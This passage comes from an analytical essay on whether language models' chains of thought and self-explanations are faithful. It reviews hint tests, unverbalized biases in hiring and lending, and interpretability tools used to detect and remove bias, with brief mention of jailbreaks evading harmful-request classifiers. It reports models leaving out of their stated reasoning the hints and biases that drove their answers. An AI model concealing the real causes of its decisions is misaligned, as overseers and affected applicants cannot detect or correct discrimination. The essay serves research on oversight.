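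Sarkar thinks these texts are still useful for testing an output. Someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula mostly needs to know how the formula works, not how the model came up with it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends treating self-explanations as arguments to examine, but adds that acting on an unfaithful one is not safe. The recruiter can check the claim about management experience against the application, whether or not it was the model's reason. But the applicant suspects that the model penalised parental leave, so they need to know what actually caused the output.

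Sarkar's argument is weaker against a chain of thought, because the model reads its earlier steps as it writes the later ones. In a long calculation, the text can hold intermediate results that the model needs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that the written steps may be part of the computation in some hard tasks, but think researchers should test this task by task.

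### Tampering with the written steps

One such test is to change the model's written reasoning and see whether its answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of a fictional population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model wrote that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and chose that option. When the researchers inserted a mistaken step that used 20% instead of 24%, the model went on to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

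Here the model clearly used its written steps. On algebra problems like this one, the chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of science questions it did so less than 10% of the time, and on the easiest of these the model was right 96% of the time with or without it. Replacing the steps with rows of dots did not improve the answers, while paraphrasing them made little difference to accuracy. This suggests that the benefit came from what the steps said, and not from extra computing time or a code hidden in the wording. (Other models can learn to benefit from meaningless filler, according to experiments that Barez and colleagues cite.)

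Larger models depended less on their written steps in most of the tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) suggests a fairly benign explanation, that larger models may already have learned the information in the steps. A model that has learned the boiling point of water will give the same answer after someone deletes the sentence stating it, even if that sentence correctly described the basis of the answer.

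Passing this kind of test is not enough to show that a model's account is true either. The model might write steps to fit an answer it got from somewhere else, and then follow them exactly.

### Planting a hint

To detect this, researchers can plant a cause themselves and look for it in the text. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
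2. Ask again with a hint that favours a wrong answer, for instance that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to C.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The result is a simple fraction:

faithfulness rate = switches that acknowledge the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

Suppose a model switches its answer on 100 of 500 questions and acknowledges the professor's suggestion in 25 of those cases. Its acknowledgement rate is 25%, and in the other 75 cases it argues for C as if nobody had suggested it. Some switches might have happened anyway, because a model can answer the same question differently on another run. Herrewijnen and colleagues criticise tests that ignore this. If 10 of the unacknowledged switches were accidental, excluding them would raise the rate to 25 of 90, or 28%.

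Miles Turpin and colleagues published an early version of this test in 2023. They arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter on the next question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

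Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, the newest from early 2026. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and the rate at which they acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. The test did not include any of the leading commercial models of 2026.

These numbers are not evidence of progress since 2025, because DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in Young's test, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues' and 59% in another by James Chua and Owain Evans. Young suggests that the hints in the new test were more explicit, that the judge accepted a broader range of responses as acknowledgement, and that the hosted model may have changed.

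The choice of judging method matters a great deal. Young used two methods on the same texts. In the first, the model Claude Sonnet 4 classified each text by whether its reasoning depended on the hint. The second accepted any text with a telltale phrase, such as "the professor said", and sent only the rest to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
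|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer hidden in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the grading software expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes from the first column that models are worst at acknowledging social pressure. But the professor's opinion, which ranks second-lowest in that column, ranks highest in the second. A text that mentions the professor and then gives other reasons for C would pass the second method but could fail the first, and it isn't obvious which result is right.

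Readers may also never see the text that acknowledges the hint. Young searched for keywords and found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar analysis of 12 models, which mentioned the hint only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases and nowhere in 11.8%. Young describes leaving the hint out of the answer as suppression, but the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so short replies without reasons are to be expected. The omission still matters to anyone who sees only the answer or a provider's summary of the reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn that such summaries can remove hesitation and self-correction and make the reasoning look more coherent than it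 was.

### Four criteria

In their position paper, Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not an explanation unless someone has verified it. They propose four criteria for a faithful one:

- *Causal relevance*: each step matters to the answer. If you could replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- *Causal dependence*: the conclusion rests on the stated reasoning and not on something else.
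- *Completeness*: the text discloses every critical cause, though not every internal calculation.
- *Soundness*: the steps meet the standards of good reasoning in the field, such as logic or law.

In one of their examples, a right-angled triangle has short sides of 5 and 12 cm, a third side of 13 cm and a perimeter of 30 cm. If the prompt contains the false sum 5 + 12 + 13 = 32 and the model answers 32 without mentioning that sum, the answer fails causal dependence. If the model writes that the third side is 16 cm but then adds 13 and gets 30, the step with the mistake fails causal relevance. Completeness can fail even when every step looks fine, for example when a model says it added two numbers digit by digit but partly used a shortcut.

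Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly, but then describe all four criteria as jointly necessary. Yet a text that accurately reports a bad argument seems faithful, and it would be useful to an auditor. Soundness is also hard to judge by reading. Li and colleagues had a jury of three language models grade other models' security analyses of computer code, giving it the code and the reference answers. The jury graded 42% of one model's analyses correctly, whereas accepting every analysis would have been right for 53%. It also unanimously accepted an analysis whose claimed flaw was technically impossible.

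Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers that used chains of thought, to find out how much researchers rely on them. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or safety argument depended on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's computation. Another 15.2% presented the chain of thought as an explanation but did not rely on it for a method or safety argument. The share that relied on it was 40% in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and 38% in autonomous systems (14 of 37), though these samples are small.

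The papers date from April 2024 to June 2025, so nearly all appeared before researchers could have taken Chen and colleagues' results into account, but Turpin's and Lanham's results had been public since 2023. The count is good evidence that many researchers ignored early warnings, but not much evidence of what they do now.

### Incomplete or false?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) responds to an earlier version of the position paper, objecting that a hint test checks for one planted cause and ignores everything else in the text. A short account of a computation spread across billions of parameters has to leave things out, so an omission may make the account incomplete but not false.

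Researchers gave three small models a hint, and in at least 80% of the cases where the hint changed a model's answer, the model's written reasoning did not mention it. The researchers then replaced the reasoning that omitted the hint with an ellipsis. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many of the experiments and 60% in one, so the reasoning had affected the answers even though it omitted the hint.

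They also let the models try again. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was in metadata or visual marks, extra attempts barely helped. Zaman and Srivastava see the improvement as a sign that the models had left the hint out for brevity. But a rejected applicant gets only one explanation, which may omit the real cause even if another attempt would have mentioned it.

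Their most interesting experiment separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. The hint might act directly, or it might change the written reasoning, which then changes the answer. By combining prompts and texts from different runs, the researchers could measure each route. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Prompt | Reasoning text | Probability of the hinted answer |
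|---|---|---|
| Without hint | Written without hint | 0.10 |
| With hint | Written without hint | 0.30 |
| Without hint | Written with hint, but not mentioning it | 0.45 |

The direct effect is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, and the effect through the text is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. For the professor's opinion, the effect through the text was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. The texts therefore influenced the models' answers, rather than only justifying answers that were already fixed.

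This corrects the view that chains of thought have no effect on a model's answer, but it doesn't explain why the model chose C. The reasoning in the third row leads the model to C, but the model wrote it that way because of a professor whom the text never mentions. If the unmentioned influence were an applicant's religion instead, the reasoning would still lead the model to refuse the application, and it would conceal discrimination. The reasoning would be incomplete, and the missing part would be what the applicant most needs to know.

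Barez and colleagues reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and Barez and colleagues would keep using them for communication and monitoring. Both groups want researchers to combine several tests.

Combining tests is useful only if the tests themselves work, and checking that requires cases where the true reason is known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), also by Zaman and Srivastava, creates such cases by editing models. For example, if researchers edit a model so that it places the Louvre in Rome, an explanation that relies on Rome describes the edited model better than one that relies on Paris. A test's *diagnosticity* is the share of such pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the higher score:

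diagnosticity = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs

A test that ranks 70 of 100 pairs correctly scores 0.7, and guessing would score about 0.5. Tests that measure shifts in probability generally did better than tests that only record whether the answer changed, which favours methods like the one in the table above. Still, an explanation that relies on an edited fact is a much simpler case than a hiring decision with many causes.

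### Predicting and disclosing what changes an answer

A model that understands its own decisions should be able to say what would reverse them. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters. Each model classified a text, such as a film review, and then tried to edit it as little as possible while changing its own classification. The researchers then gave the model the edited text to classify. The share of edits that changed the classification rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

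This is some of the best evidence that larger models give better accounts of themselves, and it does not contradict Lanham and colleagues, who measured how much an answer depends on the written steps. But in the film reviews, a larger model may just be better at editing, since changing "brilliant" to "dreadful" would reverse almost any reader's verdict. The edits would show self-knowledge only if they worked better on the model that made them than on other models of equal ability.

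In one variation, the researchers asked models to name the key evidence before editing. The edits became smaller and closer to what human annotators had marked as important, but they reversed the model's classification less often. Prompt designers therefore face a risk that a change can make explanations more plausible but less faithful, as it did here.

Developers could also train models to disclose what affects them. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) insert a word or phrase into a question and compare the model's answers with and without it. In their illustration, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says Jordan wants to be helpful. If Jordan *secretly* stays late, the model says Jordan wants to take the credit. A faithful explanation would mention "secretly" because adding it changed the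 answer, and would omit the word if it had made no difference.

This is stricter than the hint test, which looks only at cases where the answer changed. Suppose researchers insert 100 phrases and half of them change the answer:

| | Changed the answer, mentioned | Changed the answer, not mentioned | No change, mentioned | No change, not mentioned | Hint test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
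| Selective model | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Model that mentions everything | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The second model gets a perfect score on the hint test, but its explanations give no information about which phrases mattered. Cheah and colleagues therefore measure the correlation between how much a phrase influences the answer and whether the explanation mentions it, and they reward a model during training when the two agree. Two 8-billion-parameter models scored near zero before training. After training, the best score was 0.664 on familiar kinds of question and 0.691 on unfamiliar ones.

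The models could also learn to predict, when asked directly, whether a phrase would change their answer. This is evidence against Sarkar's stronger claim that self-explanations cannot reflect what produced an answer, although another model might have learned the same predictions from the same data. The ability did not carry over to the models' explanations, which improved only when the researchers rewarded the models for disclosing such influences.

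The training also transferred poorly to other kinds of influence. After learning to disclose random words, one model became somewhat better at disclosing a user's stated opinion, but training it to disclose opinions didn't make it better at disclosing random words. The second model showed no such transfer. A developer who trains a model to mention inserted words therefore can't assume that it will also mention an applicant's race or parental leave.

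### Biases that the stated reasons leave out

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for such influences in hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Their search is automatic:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes features that might affect decisions.
2. For each feature, it writes instructions for producing two versions of an application that differ only in that feature.
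3. The model under test decides on both versions, writing a chain of thought each time.
4. If the decisions differ more often in one direction than chance would explain, the feature has an effect.
5. If the reasoning cites the feature in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed, the researchers count it as an *unverbalized bias*.

Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and gave the applicant's debts relative to income as the reason. It approved the other on the grounds that good creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Each decision looks reasonable on its own.

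Across 2,500 applications, the model approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 92 approvals. For instance, if 200 pairs had received different decisions, 146 would have favoured the minority religion and 54 the majority one. The model mentioned religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

All seven models tested had at least one unverbalized bias. Every gender bias favoured women and every racial or ethnic one favoured minorities, mostly by 2 to 6 points. Some of the other biases would have been hard to guess. Two models preferred loan applications written in a formal tone, and one preferred job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description mentioned no languages.

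Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect, including legitimate ones, and their search can find only effects that the first model proposes. Rewriting an application may also change more than the intended feature. But when they planted biases in a model, the method found 85% of those that the model was instructed to keep out of its reasoning, and never flagged one that the model stated openly.

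A model that often mentions race is not necessarily fairer. Grok 4.1 Fast speculated about applicants' backgrounds far more than the other models did, and in loan decisions it described those backgrounds as irrelevant. The method counts even such a dismissal as a mention, so race could influence a model that calls it irrelevant without that bias appearing in the results.

When a hiring model's reasons do not mention a factor, a tribunal can infer little from the omission. As a rough illustration, suppose the tribunal thinks there is a 50% chance that parental leave caused a rejection, and that the model would mention the leave 12.4% of the time if it was the cause and never if it was not. If the reasons do not mention the leave, the tribunal should lower its estimate only to 47%, though a mention would be much more informative.

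Requiring a model to give reasons might lead it to decide more carefully, even if the reasons are unreliable. Arcuschin and colleagues found smaller biases than an earlier study of the same résumés, and they point out that the earlier study found that a chain of thought reduced bias. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with and without requiring them to write a rationale of two or three sentences before the decision. The researchers wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The résumés contained no names, but these details suggested the applicant's ethnicity and gender.

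The models tended to favour résumés that suggested a Chinese man and to rank those suggesting Malay or Indian women lowest. The table shows the average gap between the most and least favoured groups:

| | Without rationale | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two résumés: gap in how often each group wins | 6.5 points | 7.2 points |
| Scoring résumés separately: gap in how often each group gets the top score | 6.3 points | 7.2 points |

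When models had to give reasons, the gaps grew slightly on average, but some models became fairer and others less fair, and the pattern across models was not statistically significant. Requiring reasons is not a dependable way to reduce discrimination, though the evidence that it makes discrimination worse is weak. An employer would have to compare the prompt with and without this requirement on the model it uses.

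## Reading a language model's reasons from its internal workings

A hiring model's written reasons may omit what caused its decision, but anything in an application that affected the decision must first have affected the model's *activations*. These are the numbers, often several thousand, that each layer of a language model produces for each token and that later layers work from. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, which Atakishiyev and colleagues distinguish from explaining individual outputs, hope to find the model's real reasons in its activations. But unless developers have built the model to be interpretable, its activations aren't labelled with what they represent.

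### Probes and directions

A *linear probe* is a small classifier that uses activations to predict whether some concept is present:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability. To build a probe for parental leave, a researcher would collect activations from applications that mention leave and applications that don't, then choose w and b to tell the two groups apart. For example, with only two activations, if h = (2, 1), w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5, the sum is (1.5 × 2) − (1 × 1) − 0.5 = 1.5, which σ converts to 82%.

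An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about parental leave, but the model may not use that information. Similarly, a recruiter can notice that an applicant has children without holding it against them.

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers can change it. Many concepts seem to correspond to a *direction* in the space of activations, which researchers usually estimate by subtracting one average from another:

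d = average h with the concept − average h without it

Adding a multiple of d to the activations strengthens the concept. To remove it, researchers scale d to length 1, call the result u, and subtract the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

If the model then rejects fewer parents, the information about leave was probably affecting its decisions, though the edit may also have disturbed something else.

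### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Researchers can use probes and directions to find only the concepts they have thought to look for. They would also like to list all the concepts a model is using, but single neurons (the units inside a layer) seemed unsuitable for this because many respond to apparently unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

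A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few items from a long list of *features*:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂f + b₂

The list f contains the strength of each feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to make the reconstruction ĥ close to h while keeping most of f at zero, for example by minimising |h − ĥ|² + λ Σfᵢ. If only two features are active, with strengths 2 and 1.5, then ĥ is a constant plus 2 times the first feature's direction plus 1.5 times the second's. People or language models then label each feature by reading texts that activate it.

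An *attribution graph* traces how features affect one another and the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, build a *replacement model* that imitates part of the original using readable features. On a given prompt, the contribution of feature s to feature t is

contribution = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the strength of s and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection. The graph shows the largest contributions.

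*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using a replacement model with 30 million features. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California ones, it answered "Sacramento".

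### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku correctly answers that 36 + 59 = 95. According to the graph, it uses two paths at once. One path estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a number near 92. On the other path, features work like a lookup table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

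When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is a good justification because anyone can use it to check the sum, but the graph shows that the model used a different method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and that it learned to add by a separate process.

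*J-Space*, an article on a related technique, lists three things researchers need before concluding that a model uses an internal representation: a way to identify it, evidence that it has a causal role, and evidence that the model uses it in different contexts. There is good evidence that the lookup feature for 6 and 9 meets all three criteria. The feature is also active when the model predicts the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering starts after 1959, which requires adding 36 to 1959 to get 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

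Such clear results are not typical. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even their successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Where the replacement model fails to match the original, the graph contains "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The graph also takes as given the model's attention patterns, which determine what information moves between tokens. This could be a serious omission for a rejected applicant, because the graph might show that a sentence about parental leave mattered without showing why the model drew on it.

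The researchers also prune the graphs and group features by hand, so they treat each graph as a hypothesis to test on the original model. In one medical case, a pregnant patient had high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. The graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication not named in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's most likely suggestion was to ask about appetite. Lindsey and colleagues warn that this does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert.

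### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

The most direct test of whether these methods can make decisions fairer is *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). The researchers gave language models real résumés from IT workers, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination.

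With simple prompts, the warnings seemed to work. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of Meta's culture from its careers page, the gap between Black and white applicants' interview rates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small, an open-weight model. Three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking these models for brief reasoning removed the gaps, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back.

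Across the experiments, the differences by race or gender reached 12% and always favoured Black and female applicants. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description had little effect.

The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed. In one case, the model accepted "Tamika Williams", citing transferable skills from her government work, and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, citing in part his government and military background.

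Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open-weight models. For each layer, the procedure was:

1. Calculate the average activations for each group, r₊ and r₋, using a separate set of artificial decision scenarios.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by how much that activation normally varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along u: b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
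4. Move every activation v to that midpoint: v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8) and the two groups average 2 and 6 along it, so b = 4. An applicant with activations (5, 5) has a value of 3 + 4 = 7 along u. The edit subtracts 3u and leaves (3.2, 2.6), whose value along u is 4. Every other applicant also ends up at 4 along u, so u no longer distinguishes them. The researchers made the edit for both race and gender, at every token and in every layer.

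The gaps fell below 2.5% in every test and usually below 1%. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college alumni network, with Howard and Morehouse suggesting a Black applicant and Georgetown and Emory a white one. Removing names from résumés would not have prevented this bias. A college can also signal other things, such as prestige, but the edit used a direction for race that came from different data, which suggests that race was at least part of the cause.

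The next table shows how the edit affected scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the share of applicants the models accepted under realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
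| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias. That is unlikely to explain all of the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. If two groups of equal size have acceptance rates 12 points apart and both move to a rate in between, the average changes by at most 6 points. The edit may also have made this model more lenient overall, which would matter to an employer with few interviews to offer. With simple prompts, acceptance changed by at most 1.8 points.

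This is good evidence that race and gender were affecting decisions, even though the reasons the models gave didn't mention them. But the researchers found the bias by swapping names, which anyone can do without seeing inside the model. Access to the activations mainly helped them correct the bias.

The researchers also tried to predict from the activations which models would become biased under realistic prompts. Models with more influential features for race and gender seemed to become more biased, but the researchers drew no firm conclusion because they had only a few models and many ways to run the analysis.

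### What sparse autoencoders miss

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at recognising harmful requests. Some of the requests were disguised by "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with unfamiliar jailbreaks.

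| Classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on all activations | Nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit even the training examples |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Fitted the training examples, but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones |
| The same approach, after further training of the autoencoder on chats | Closed about half the gap to the linear probe |

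A linear probe did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activations, so the autoencoder had probably discarded relevant information. Smith and colleagues decided to give research on autoencoders a lower priority, though they had found them helpful for spotting misleading patterns in their own training data.

Marks, who co-wrote the hiring study, objected that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce a better classifier than a probe. Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable when nobody has data that separate the unwanted influence from everything else, since a probe needs labelled examples. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about recognising harmful intent, and that such a large gap suggests the autoencoders failed to find the right concepts. Marks seems right about what the experiment can prove. But the probe is the better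 tool for an auditor who suspects a particular bias, because that auditor can usually make labelled examples by changing names on résumés.

Other tests suggest that the missing information is substantial. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial data with known features. Three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of these features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a language model predicts text when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer. The model typically did only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

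Researchers can also find convincing patterns where none exist. Probes, autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon. Statistical methods that were standard at the time appeared to detect activity related to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing many parts of the brain at once. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

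### Are single neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape common to both. Many other neurons that appear to mix unrelated concepts started with one concept and expanded to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself".

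Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units. In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, roughly 90% of these units have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on how strong an activation must be to be included and on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the theory a working hypothesis.

Two groups soon published more detailed evidence. At Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, a language model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since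 even a description as crude as "American places" would separate passages about Colorado from most random ones. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written for an Anthropic fellowship programme, examines what neurons contribute to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Making a model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons, but most of those neurons stood for concepts related to the fact.

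Critics question how much this helps. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. His estimate does not directly contradict the 90% figure, because someone can know what each employee of a bank does and still not know why the bank refused a loan.

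inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons such an account would have to cover. The study tested 23 open-weight models, and allowed each the same 2.9% rise in error as in Goodfire's experiment. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At that rate, a sentence of eight tokens would involve about 2.3 million neuron activations, even if every neuron had a clear label. Most of them probably have little to do with the claim a rejected applicant wants to dispute, but somebody has to work out which ones do.

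Readable neurons may still be useful for finding faults. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that a model had learned in further training. The neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### An auditor, a court and a refused applicant

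An auditor with access to a model's weights has the most to gain. The auditor might notice an unsuspected influence by reading the labels on active features or neurons, much as the doctors in the pneumonia project could read the asthma rule. Such a lead needs little validation beforehand, because the auditor can check it by rerunning the model on altered applications.

To certify that an edit has removed a bias, an auditor should test the model on prompts like those in real use, since Karvonen and Marks's models looked fair until the prompts became realistic. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) likewise argues that findings about a model's internals depend on the prompts researchers study. The auditor should also compare the edit with edits along random directions.

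Suppose changing the name reverses 100 of 1,000 decisions. If the race edit reduces this to 10 and random edits of the same size leave it at about 95, the name probably affected the decisions through the race direction. If random edits reduce it to 20, the race edit may just make the model less sensitive to everything in the application.

A court ruling on a single rejection needs to know how often the method is wrong. Suppose race was decisive in 50 of 1,000 rejections, and the method detects 90% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. It will flag 45 rejections correctly and 95 wrongly, so only about a third of the flagged rejections will be ones where race was decisive. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, that share would rise to more than four fifths.

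Researchers could estimate these rates by planting biases in models and testing whether experts can find them. The "quarter of prompts" figure for attribution graphs reflects how satisfying the researchers found the graphs, so it cannot serve as an error rate. The court and the other side's expert would also need access to the exact model and prompt behind the rejection.

If the dispute concerns a name or a sentence about parental leave, repeated runs of the model with that detail changed may be all the evidence the court needs. Evidence from activations is more useful when clues to race are spread across an application, in the applicant's college, hobby and writing style, because editing the activations can remove much of their combined effect at once.

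An applicant who is refused an interview needs a plain statement, such as "without information about race, the model would have recommended an interview", and someone independent to confirm it. They could do little with a graph of features or a list of neurons. The employer usually can't run the test behind such a statement, because it rents the model and has no access to its weights. Only the AI company could run it, and that company has an interest in the result.

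The company might also report that removing race made no difference to the model's decisions. This would be limited evidence, because the edit removes only the information along one direction and the model may hold related information elsewhere. The method also would not yet help the applicant who took parental leave. Karvonen and Marks tested only two racial groups and two genders, so someone would first have to find a direction for parental leave and show that editing it changes the model's decisions.
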